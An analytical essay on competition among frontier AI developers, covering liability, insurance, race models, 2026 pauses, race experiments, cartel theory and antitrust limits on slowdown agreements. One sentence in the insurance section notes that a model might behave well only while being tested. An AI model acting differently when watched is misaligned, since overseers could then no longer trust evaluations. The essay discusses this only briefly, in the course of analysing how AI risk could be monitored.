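Suppose, with invented numbers, that $1 billion of safety work cuts the chance of a $500 billion accident from 3% to 2%. The work is worth 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, to society. It is worth only $0.5 billion to a firm with $50 billion at stake, so that firm skips it. It is worth $2 billion to a firm with $200 billion at stake, so that firm does it. A firm breaks even with $100 billion at stake, which is what two of the smaller firms would have if they merged. But even the $200 billion firm would turn down a $3 billion measure with the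 same effect, although society would gain from it.

This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the $1 billion of work, a firm that does it is also not liable for the remaining 2% risk. The work is then worth 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion, to the smaller firm, so the firm does it. Shavell finds more generally that a negligence rule can get some firms to take full care when they would take too little under strict liability. But a court has to know how much care to require, which is hard when developers disagree about how to make a frontier model safe. And when a firm's assets are limited, neither rule reliably stops it from building something that nobody should build.

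Size therefore helps, as long as victims can collect damages from the company. A rich company might put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, and one of Shavell's remedies is to make the parent company liable too.

But a monopolist is less likely to lose future business after an accident, because its customers have nowhere else to go. Suppose victims can prove only enough to make the $200 billion firm pay $20 billion. If customers can leave for a rival, the firm could also lose much of its remaining value. If it has no rivals and its customers stay, the safety work is worth only $0.2 billion to it, less than it was worth to the $50 billion firm that stood to lose everything. A government might also bail out a company that the whole economy relies on, and Trout lists the hope of a bailout among the things that weaken a firm's reasons to be careful.

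### Launching first, or letting a rival go first

Liability also affects when a firm releases a system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with a new AI system that is unsafe with probability λ. Each firm can launch now, or test for one period and then decide whether to launch. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe system. If the system is unsafe, the firm pays L in liability and withdraws it. If both firms are in the market, each gets half the profit or pays half the liability. But a firm that launches a safe system first keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when its rival enters.

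If tests are perfect, an early launch reveals nothing that a test would not. The expected payoff from launching now is then E = (1 − λ) − λL. If E is negative, the two firms would together do best to wait. But if the two periods count equally, a firm that launches first also gains P(k − ½) in the second period, where P is the probability that both systems are safe. Both must be safe because otherwise the firm has no working rival to take customers from.

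If λ is 55%, L is 1 and k is 80% (all invented figures), launching now has an expected payoff of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. If the two systems' flaws are unrelated, both are safe about 20% of the time (0.45²), so going first gains about 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06. That is less than the expected loss of 0.10, so a firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too. But a firm that expects its rival to launch would have only half the market, and so only half the loss. That is 0.05, less than the 0.06 gain, so launching is worth it. Both firms may therefore launch early purely because each expects the other to, even though both would do better by waiting. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out.

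If the systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, the probability that both are safe rises from 20% to 45%, though each is as dangerous as before. Going first now gains 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135, which outweighs the full loss of 0.10, so each firm launches early whatever the other does. Similar technology makes the race worse because a firm whose own system is safe can be more confident that its rival's is too, and so has more to gain from reaching customers first.

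When tests are poor, similar technology can have the opposite effect. A firm can then learn from a rival's launch whether its own system is safe, while the rival takes the risk, so each firm would like the other to go first. Sometimes neither launches, although a single owner of both systems would launch at least one to find out. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", meaning fewer launches than would maximise the firms' joint profits. But they also find that society does best when nobody launches early, if the possible harm to society is large enough and the two periods count about equally. In that case, two rivals that wait for each other are safer than a monopolist.

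If the expected payoff from launching at once (E) is positive, even a monopolist launches at once, so a merger doesn't change the timing. When the chance that a system is unsafe is 1%, E is positive as long as the firm's liability is less than 99 times the profit from a safe launch. A developer that could never pay that much has no reason to wait, however few rivals it has. This is the judgment-proof problem, and for unlikely catastrophes it may matter more than the number of developers.

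A monopolist facing the right liability would launch when society would want it to. Choi and colleagues put that liability at D/(1 + C), where D is the harm to society and C is the benefit to customers, both as multiples of the firm's profit. If customers gain as much as the firm does, C is 1 and the right liability is half the harm, because the firm also gets only half the benefit. Adding a rival can cause a race even when liability is right. Choi and colleagues therefore favour measures that shrink the first-mover advantage or make systems less alike, and direct regulation where those are not enough.

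The model has only two firms, and they cannot spend money to make their systems safer, so it addresses their timing rather than how careful they are. It also assumes that withdrawing an unsafe system ends the harm, which would not be true if people had lost control of it. Splitting liability between the firms makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, but less sense for an accident that a single copy could cause. If each firm were fully liable for its own unsafe system, the race driven by fear of missing out in the example above would disappear.

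### Could insurers supply the discipline?

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to check how careful its customers are. But Shavell points out that a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to buy full cover, because much of the premium would go towards losses it would never have to pay. In the example of $500 billion in harm, a fair premium for a 3% risk is $15 billion, while the $50 billion firm expects to lose only $1.5 billion without insurance.

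A government could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can check whether the firm has done the $1 billion of safety work, it can cut the premium from $15 billion to $10 billion once the work is done. The firm then has a financial reason to do the work, because it saves $5 billion, the work's full value to society. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care. Compulsory insurance may then leave firms less careful than they would be without it, although having to pay the premium would still discourage projects whose expected harm exceeds their profit. Shavell observes that insurers can check safety devices more easily than staff training. An AI insurer could probably check who has access to a model's weights, but would struggle to tell whether the model behaves well only when it is being tested.

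People who are insured tend to take less care, which is called moral hazard. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this. They can set premiums by risk, monitor their customers, refuse cover, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. But they have also underpriced risks to win business, and encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. Trout thinks insurers could make frontier AI safer, but only if governments intervene. Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, which policies usually exclude, and steering them towards a single specialised insurer, which would remove competition between insurers but not between developers. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, like those that some nuclear utilities own.

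A mutual needs several developers, however. With only one left, it would be an insurer owned by the single firm it covers, known as a pure captive, and Trout wants to ban pure captives. Compulsory insurance could also reduce the number of developers, because such requirements can shut out firms with few assets, as Shavell notes in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005).

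Insurers can also run out of money. A mutual insurer with $100 billion could not fully cover a $500 billion accident, and no one would survive human extinction to collect on a policy against it. Shavell's other remedies include safety regulation and criminal penalties, which can influence a firm's decisions before an accident even if the firm could never pay for the damage.

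## How have AI developers behaved under competition?

Developers slowed down several times in 2026 with rivals close behind, as when Meta delayed its Muse agent. But some developers' safety policies let them relax their precautions or skip a pause depending on what their rivals do.

### Policies that depend on rivals

Many developers publish a document that explains how they will manage the risks of more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Most such measures are still voluntary, so a company can usually rewrite its rules.

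OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model with High capability adds to an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without adequate safeguards. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more careful than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

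Under these conditions, the clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer's, but not below it. The number of developers matters because any one of them can trigger the clause. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two rivals and 61% with nine.

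The clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help from a rival's model, OpenAI protects fewer people by making its model refuse. It makes much less sense for accidents, since a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model easier to control. The clause does not distinguish between misuse and accidents, although the condition about overall risk should rule out the worst cases.

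Rivals can also influence OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. The internal group that judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, although it may redact or summarise parts of it.

Anthropic's policy depends on how close its rivals are. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Unlike OpenAI's clause, which applies only if a rival behaves badly, Anthropic's policy lets it continue even when its close rivals are careful. This is much like the 2013 race model by Armstrong and his co-authors,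 in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

These texts are good evidence that developers think about competitors when they set safety rules. They are weaker evidence of how developers behave, because a company can write an exception into its rules and never use it.

The reports about safety testing describe what developers did, but they are harder to interpret. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition is an obvious explanation, but OpenAI was also automating its tests to keep up with more frequent releases. Its new framework relied on automated evaluations, with occasional, slower studies by experts. A shorter review could therefore include as many tests as before, though it would probably give people less time to look for problems that nobody had thought to test for.

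### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new safeguards to a July security incident involving its own AI agents and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities.

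The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company did slow down, more than a year after writing that rule. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also began to rewrite the framework, and puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level, and OpenAI began releasing it with stronger safeguards.

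Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. Training environments are simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

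The delays continued after October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new requirements that slow releases, including stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI also now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and said no specific incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

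These decisions count against the strongest claim about racing, that no company can slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for international coordination on the pace of AI development, and that signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the companies' inability to act alone. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone for weeks at a time, even though the other company and Google were close behind.

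But a delay of a few weeks may do a developer little harm. In Gan's scenario with three equal labs, a lab's chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 31% if it falls six weeks behind, and to 17% if it falls a full year behind. In November OpenAI was still close to the top of Artificial Analysis's index. A developer that accepts a six-week delay might still refuse a year-long one, but nobody has yet tested this.

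OpenAI says in a post, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gives no figure. The post argues for shared standards, so OpenAI had a reason to stress this. OpenAI also complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. That uncertainty matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can stop safely only if they soon learn whether others have stopped.

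The motives are also unclear. After a public security failure, a company that changes nothing may lose customers, attract lawsuits and provoke regulators. The summer's pauses may therefore reflect competitive pressure, fear of governments, or managers' own alarm. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of voluntary caution, but it came around the time that the company's newest model took a clear lead on the same index, so it also fits a policy of pausing only when ahead.

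### People and language models in a simulated race

Experiments can hold constant much of what changes in the real industry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play rival companies and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a player one step forward, and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, for example 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the players split them if they tied.

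The winner, but not the loser, then risked losing everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that players' general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then searched the data for other patterns and found the result in the title.

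The clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice.

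Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated relationship is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. This may be partly because unsafe players move faster and so tend to be ahead. The data therefore don't fully support the paper's title.

The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to be reckless, because a player who was sure to lose earned more from choosing Unsafe and risked nothing. A real developer that has fallen behind can still cause a disaster, and that disaster can hurt its rivals and everyone else, whereas a disaster in the game could not hurt others. Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment cannot show what a third would change.

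In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) used language models as the players. The team, which includes both researchers who ran the human study, first had seven models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the models made unsafe choices between 17% (OpenAI's GPT-5-nano) and 83% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) of the time, compared with 56% for people.

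Two small OpenAI models then played in races of three, four and five companies. In each race, copies of one model ran all the companies. The 180 races produced 6,120 decisions.

| Share of unsafe choices | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of companies grew. But Pham and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to group size, because the payoffs changed too. If every company chooses Safe, their formula gives each one a third of a point per round in a race of three, zero in a race of four, and minus a fifth of a point in a race of five. They also ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and had no matching two-company races for comparison.

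The wording of the instructions mattered far more than the number of companies. Changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of unsafe choices by 98 percentage points. It is also doubtful that such models follow the game, since another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round had changed the race only 22% of the time. The human experiment is the better guide to how a company's managers might react to a rival, and the language-model version provides almost no evidence about how many rivals are too many.

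### Different conduct in the same market

Developers that compete in the same market differ widely in how they treat safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades them in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba a D−.

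The three companies that led on capability in 2026 also had the best safety grades, the opposite of what we would expect if cutting corners were the way to win. This gives some support to the view that competition rewards the safer developer, but customers may have played no part. Rich companies can afford larger safety teams, and developers with the most dangerous models have the most reason to build safeguards. The pattern also fits the 2013 race model, in which weaker teams take more risks when each team knows only its own capability.

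The index compares companies that all face roughly the same number of rivals, so it cannot show how any of them would behave with fewer or more. Comparing years does not show this either, because the group of companies at the frontier changed little between early 2025 and late 2026. Over the same period, their models became far more capable, security incidents drew public attention, and governments began to turn voluntary practices into law. OpenAI, for instance, published a governance framework to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union.

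A better test would need the number of developers to change for reasons that had little to do with safety, such as a merger made for financial reasons. It would also need records of how carefully the remaining companies tested their models before and after the change. A single merger would still be only one case, and it might change the gap between the leading developers as well as their number.

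## Can a few developers agree to slow down more easily than many?

Each pause or delay of 2026 was one company's own decision and lasted weeks. A slowdown of a year or more would probably require an agreement, because a developer that held back alone for that long would fall far behind. Price-fixing cartels face a similar problem. Every member gains if all of them limit sales, but each gains even more by secretly selling extra.

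### The condition for a cartel

Suppose N equal firms sell the same product and can together earn a monopoly profit of Π per period. If they all keep to the agreed price, each earns Π/N. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost Π, but only until the others notice. From then on, all the firms price at cost and make no profit.

Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, δ (delta), which is what a dollar next period is worth to the firm today. Keeping the agreement forever is worth Π/N × (1 + δ + δ² + …), or Π/(N(1 − δ)). Cheating is worth Π. Cooperation therefore holds only if

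**δ ≥ 1 − 1/N**

| Firms | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Levenstein and Suslow (2006) explain in *What Determines Cartel Success?* that larger cartels are harder to sustain because each extra firm shrinks everyone's share of the profit, while a firm that cheats can still take the whole market.

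The condition is easier to meet than the table suggests, because a "period" is only the time the other firms need to notice cheating and respond. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a one-year delay gives a discount factor of about 0.91, which is enough for eleven firms to cooperate. A one-month delay gives more than 0.99, enough for over a hundred. The number of firms matters more when the contest may end soon. If there is a 30% chance each period that one firm wins for good, the discount factor cannot exceed 0.70, so at most three firms can cooperate.

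### How an AI race differs

A developer that breaks an agreement to slow down may keep its lead, or win the race before anyone can respond, whereas a cartel member that cheats loses its advantage once a price war starts. Cheating is also harder to detect among developers, since they can train a model for months without showing it to anyone. But a developer that restarts the race risks a catastrophe that would destroy its own business, which gives it a reason for restraint that members of a price cartel don't have.

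A rough calculation shows how the number of developers affects the incentive to cheat. Suppose an agreement removes all danger and gives each of N developers an equal chance at a prize. A developer that cheats wins the prize unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability q and leaves nobody with anything. Cheating then improves a developer's chance of winning if 1 − q is greater than 1/N. To deter cheating, the risk of catastrophe must be at least 1 − 1/N, which is 50% for two developers and 80% for five.

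A lab that cheats may still lose. In Gan's scenario, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. With that head start, the risk needed to deter cheating falls to about 30% for two labs, 39% for three and 47% for five. It would be lower still if the losers kept a valuable business, because a cheating lab would then have more to lose. Extra developers make the agreement harder to keep in every version, but the effect is much smaller when arriving first brings little advantage.

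### Experiments and real cartels

In *Two are few and four are many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler compared laboratory markets with different numbers of firms. Players acting as firms chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose, so their combined profit was highest when they limited output. Markets with two firms limited output more than markets with four, and more of them counted as collusive. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists later studies with similar results. In one of them, output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four, and again from four to two.

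That last result comes from players who could not communicate, whereas five chief executives can talk to each other. It is therefore better evidence about whether developers would slow down without an explicit agreement than about whether they could keep a negotiated one.

The record of real cartels is less clear. Levenstein and Suslow found no simple relationship between concentration and collusion. In one sample of American cartels, 52% of those with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. The sample included only 28 larger cartels, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Another American study found that cartels lasted longer in concentrated industries. The samples are also skewed. Prosecutors may catch large cartels more easily, and two or three firms may be able to keep prices high without an explicit agreement for prosecutors to find.

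Levenstein and Suslow report that every international cartel prosecuted in the 1990s with more than about half a dozen members relied on a trade association or a government to organise it. Without a strong organiser, a large cartel can struggle to prevent price wars. The American beer cartel after Prohibition had more than 500 brewers, and price wars broke out in every year of the study. Five AI developers might manage an agreement by themselves, but fifty would probably need a regulator or an industry body to run it.

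The average cartel lasted about five years, though many collapsed within a year. Cheating caused some failures, but new competitors and disagreements over terms caused more. Successful cartels seldom relied on punishment alone. They also set up ways to monitor members, such as selling through a joint agency or reporting regularly to a third party.

Disagreements over terms could be a serious problem in AI even with few developers. A study of 151 British industries found collusion most common at moderate levels of concentration, perhaps because the firms in very concentrated industries are often unequal and want different things. A freeze on AI development would let the leader keep its lead but stop a developer in fourth place from catching up. The study also found less collusion in industries that were growing very fast, as AI is.

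Cartels can also form again after they collapse, as sugar producers showed by forming seven between 1926 and 1978. AI developers may not get another try if the first broken agreement ends in a catastrophe or in one developer winning permanently.

### When two firms hold each other back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government to make them. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed, or pace themselves by increasing their capability in step with the safe level, which carries no risk.

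Suppose, with invented numbers, that advancing at full speed adds 30% a year to a firm's profit growth, and its rival doing the same subtracts 20%. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and by 5% if both slow down to match safety.

The outcome depends on the hazard, the yearly rate at which disasters occur while the leader is above the safe level. A constant hazard has two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 5% and 15% in this example.

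| Hazard per year | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 15% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

When the hazard is below 5%, the firms gain more from the extra growth that racing brings than they lose from the danger, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. Above 15%, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

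Between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will pace only if it expects the other to. A firm that slows to half speed while its rival races loses 15 percentage points of growth, which outweighs the danger it avoids. But the loss can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then races again, ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout.

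An agreement helps most in this middle range, because it can change what each firm expects of the other. This is probably also the range where the number of firms matters, although Fudenberg and Koh model only two. If a developer is 95% sure that each rival will keep to the agreement, and its doubts about them are unrelated, it can be 81% sure that four rivals will all do so, but only 8% sure that forty-nine will.

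Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. In the example, if safety research advanced at 80% of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 6%, and permanent racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 10%.

Faster growth makes firms less willing to slow down. If profits grew ten times as fast as in the example, firms that care only about profit would see no point in slowing down until the hazard reached the lower cutoff of 50% a year, or about a 39% chance of disaster within twelve months. The model leaves out harm to everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted some of it would slow down more readily. In a fast-growing industry, whether firms count that harm may matter more than whether there are two firms or five.

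### Progress that rivals cannot see

Those results assume that each firm always knows how advanced the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays hidden for a fixed period, until its developer deploys it. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unseen for that long, and it keeps the resulting lead even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the invented numbers above and a 12% annual discount rate, firms can tolerate a delay of about 17 months when the hazard is 6% and nearly eight years when it is 10%. If all the rates were ten times as high, the tolerable delays would be a tenth as long, or less than two months in the first case.

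Outside evaluators who work inside each company and report on its unreleased models could shorten the delay. That would make an agreement possible but would not be enough to produce one, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium in this version no matter how short the delay is.

### One lab alone against a common rule

Suppose one of the three labs in Gan's scenario slows down without an agreement. It cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, the share that a common rule would set for all three. The other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Under the common rule it would fall to 6%, so one lab slowing down without an agreement achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

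A much milder rule that applies to everyone does better than that sacrifice. The best such rule that delays the end of takeoff by no more than a year lowers the probability to 47%.

The number of labs also affects how rivals respond. When one of N labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each lab has regardless. If it is worth less, they speed up. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 15 for five, so restraint is less likely to spread in a larger group. Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. This is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh's result, partly because Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period and cannot punish a rival that breaks its word.

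### What developers tried in 2026

More than 1,200 AI company employees signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta supported it (Fortune, 2026). It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down AI development if that ever became necessary. People from competing companies may all have been able to sign it because this was a smaller request than a slowdown.

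Amodei went further in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed three steps: independent evaluators embedded in each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* records, but Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown.

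The firm promises were therefore about evaluators. This is the only one of the three steps that a company can take alone without losing much time. It still addresses the problem of hidden progress, as long as the evaluators can tell rivals what they find.

The offers to slow down were conditional. In January, for example, Amodei and Hassabis supported a pause if every competitor joined. Such an offer fits the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm is willing to slow down if the other does. But it takes effect only if every competitor agrees, and Zuckerberg did not. A condition that named only the two or three closest rivals would be easier to meet.

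Economists use the term "maverick" for a firm that is unusually likely to spoil an agreement. If a more cooperative rival buys the maverick, an agreement may become much easier, even though there is only one fewer firm. A merger between two firms that were already willing to cooperate would help less. Meta trailed the top three developers on capability in late 2026, so those three could perhaps have slowed down for a while even if Meta had not joined them.

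Developers would also have to agree on when to slow down. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose fixing the trigger in advance. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a failed test would start the pause. This would spare them an argument during a crisis, but they would first have to agree on the tests.

By the end of September, Meta and the four other frontier developers had signed the White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI. In November, Gan still described the accord as the industry's latest response. OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down that autumn, but separately.

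### Developers outside the group

The strongest practical objection to such an agreement is that Chinese developers would not be part of it. The history of cartels supports this objection, since newcomers are among the most common causes of cartel failure and the danger grows with time. Three of the studies that Levenstein and Suslow review also found that cartels lasted longer when their members held more of the market.

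If the American developers stopped and the Chinese ones kept their usual pace, the seven-month gap between them would close in about seven months. If the Americans slowed to half speed, it would take about fourteen.

The real times could be longer, because a developer that learns from its rivals' models and published methods will probably slow down when there is less to learn from. The slowdown also need not end when the follower catches up, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model both sides can pace themselves after that. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but pacing there requires Chinese developers to take the danger as seriously as American ones do, and each side to be able to see what the other is training.

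An agreement to slow down needs only the few developers that can train frontier models from scratch, because people who download and alter open-weight models rarely advance the frontier. But once one of those developers reaches a dangerous capability and publishes the weights, slowing the frontier can no longer keep that capability from anyone. An agreement among American companies could therefore give them months to improve safety. A slowdown of several years would also need the leading Chinese developers, and merging two of the American companies would not bring them into the agreement.

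## May rival developers lawfully agree to slow down?

Even if American developers could keep an agreement to slow down, it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law since 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any business deal restrains trade, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. Customers who win a case can collect three times their losses.

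Courts use two tests to judge agreements between competitors. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain kinds of agreement without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or limit output. The Supreme Court explained in NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984) that courts do so because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". Companies lose under the per se rule but can win or lose under the rule of reason, so the law firm Holland & Knight is only partly right to say, in a guide to pacing agreements, that the choice of test decides the outcome.

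Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. If OpenAI sees that Anthropic has postponed a training run and independently decides to wait too, the two companies have not conspired. Since Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel behaviour alone is not enough. Sensible companies routinely watch their rivals, and a judge could hardly order one to ignore them or to train its next model faster.

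This rule favours a small group of developers over a large one. Three developers might slow down just by watching one another, much as firms in the smallest market experiments held back output, whereas fifty would probably need an explicit agreement. But developers cannot see each other's training runs, and asking rivals for confirmation starts to create evidence of an agreement.

### Four kinds of cooperation

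Sharing safety findings carries little legal risk. A court would normally apply the rule of reason, and a warning that some training method makes models deceive their testers can prevent accidents without stopping anyone from competing. Several experts pointed out in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that US antitrust authorities have already said companies may share cybersecurity information. The risk grows if a lab also describes an unreleased model and its launch date, because its rivals then learn how long they can delay their own models without falling behind. Labs could avoid this by reporting flaws through a third party that keeps launch dates confidential.

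OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only on models that were already public. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests that fear of regulators may have kept the companies from testing unreleased models. Felstead thinks deeper work on those models might face more legal uncertainty. Such work should still be easier to defend if each company remains free to decide when to release its own model.

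Courts usually apply the rule of reason to a common safety standard too, but companies can use standards to shut out competitors. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people who voted against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. Large AI developers could do something similar by writing a standard that no open-weight model can meet.

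A standard can also contain a slowdown. Holland & Knight give the example of a capability checkpoint, where a model that shows a specified dangerous ability must pass alignment tests before its developer continues. A developer may adopt such a checkpoint on its own, but if all the developers promise each other to stop there, a court could see it as a limit on output.

A cap on the pace of development is legally the riskiest of the four. Amodei suggested that companies might limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. Any of these limits could count as an output restriction, which would make it illegal per se. Holland & Knight contrast a cap with an agreement to jointly fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

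*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) shows that the legal risk depends on how a pause is arranged, using Alaga and Schuett's proposal for pauses that start when a model fails a safety test. There is little risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and much more if developers formally agree to pause. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

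Felstead also points out that a pause works only if developers notify each other, verify compliance and punish cheating, all of which help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit don't create this problem as long as each company acts alone. But if the evaluators told each company whether its rivals had slowed down, their reports would become part of the evidence of an agreement.

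### Safety as a defence

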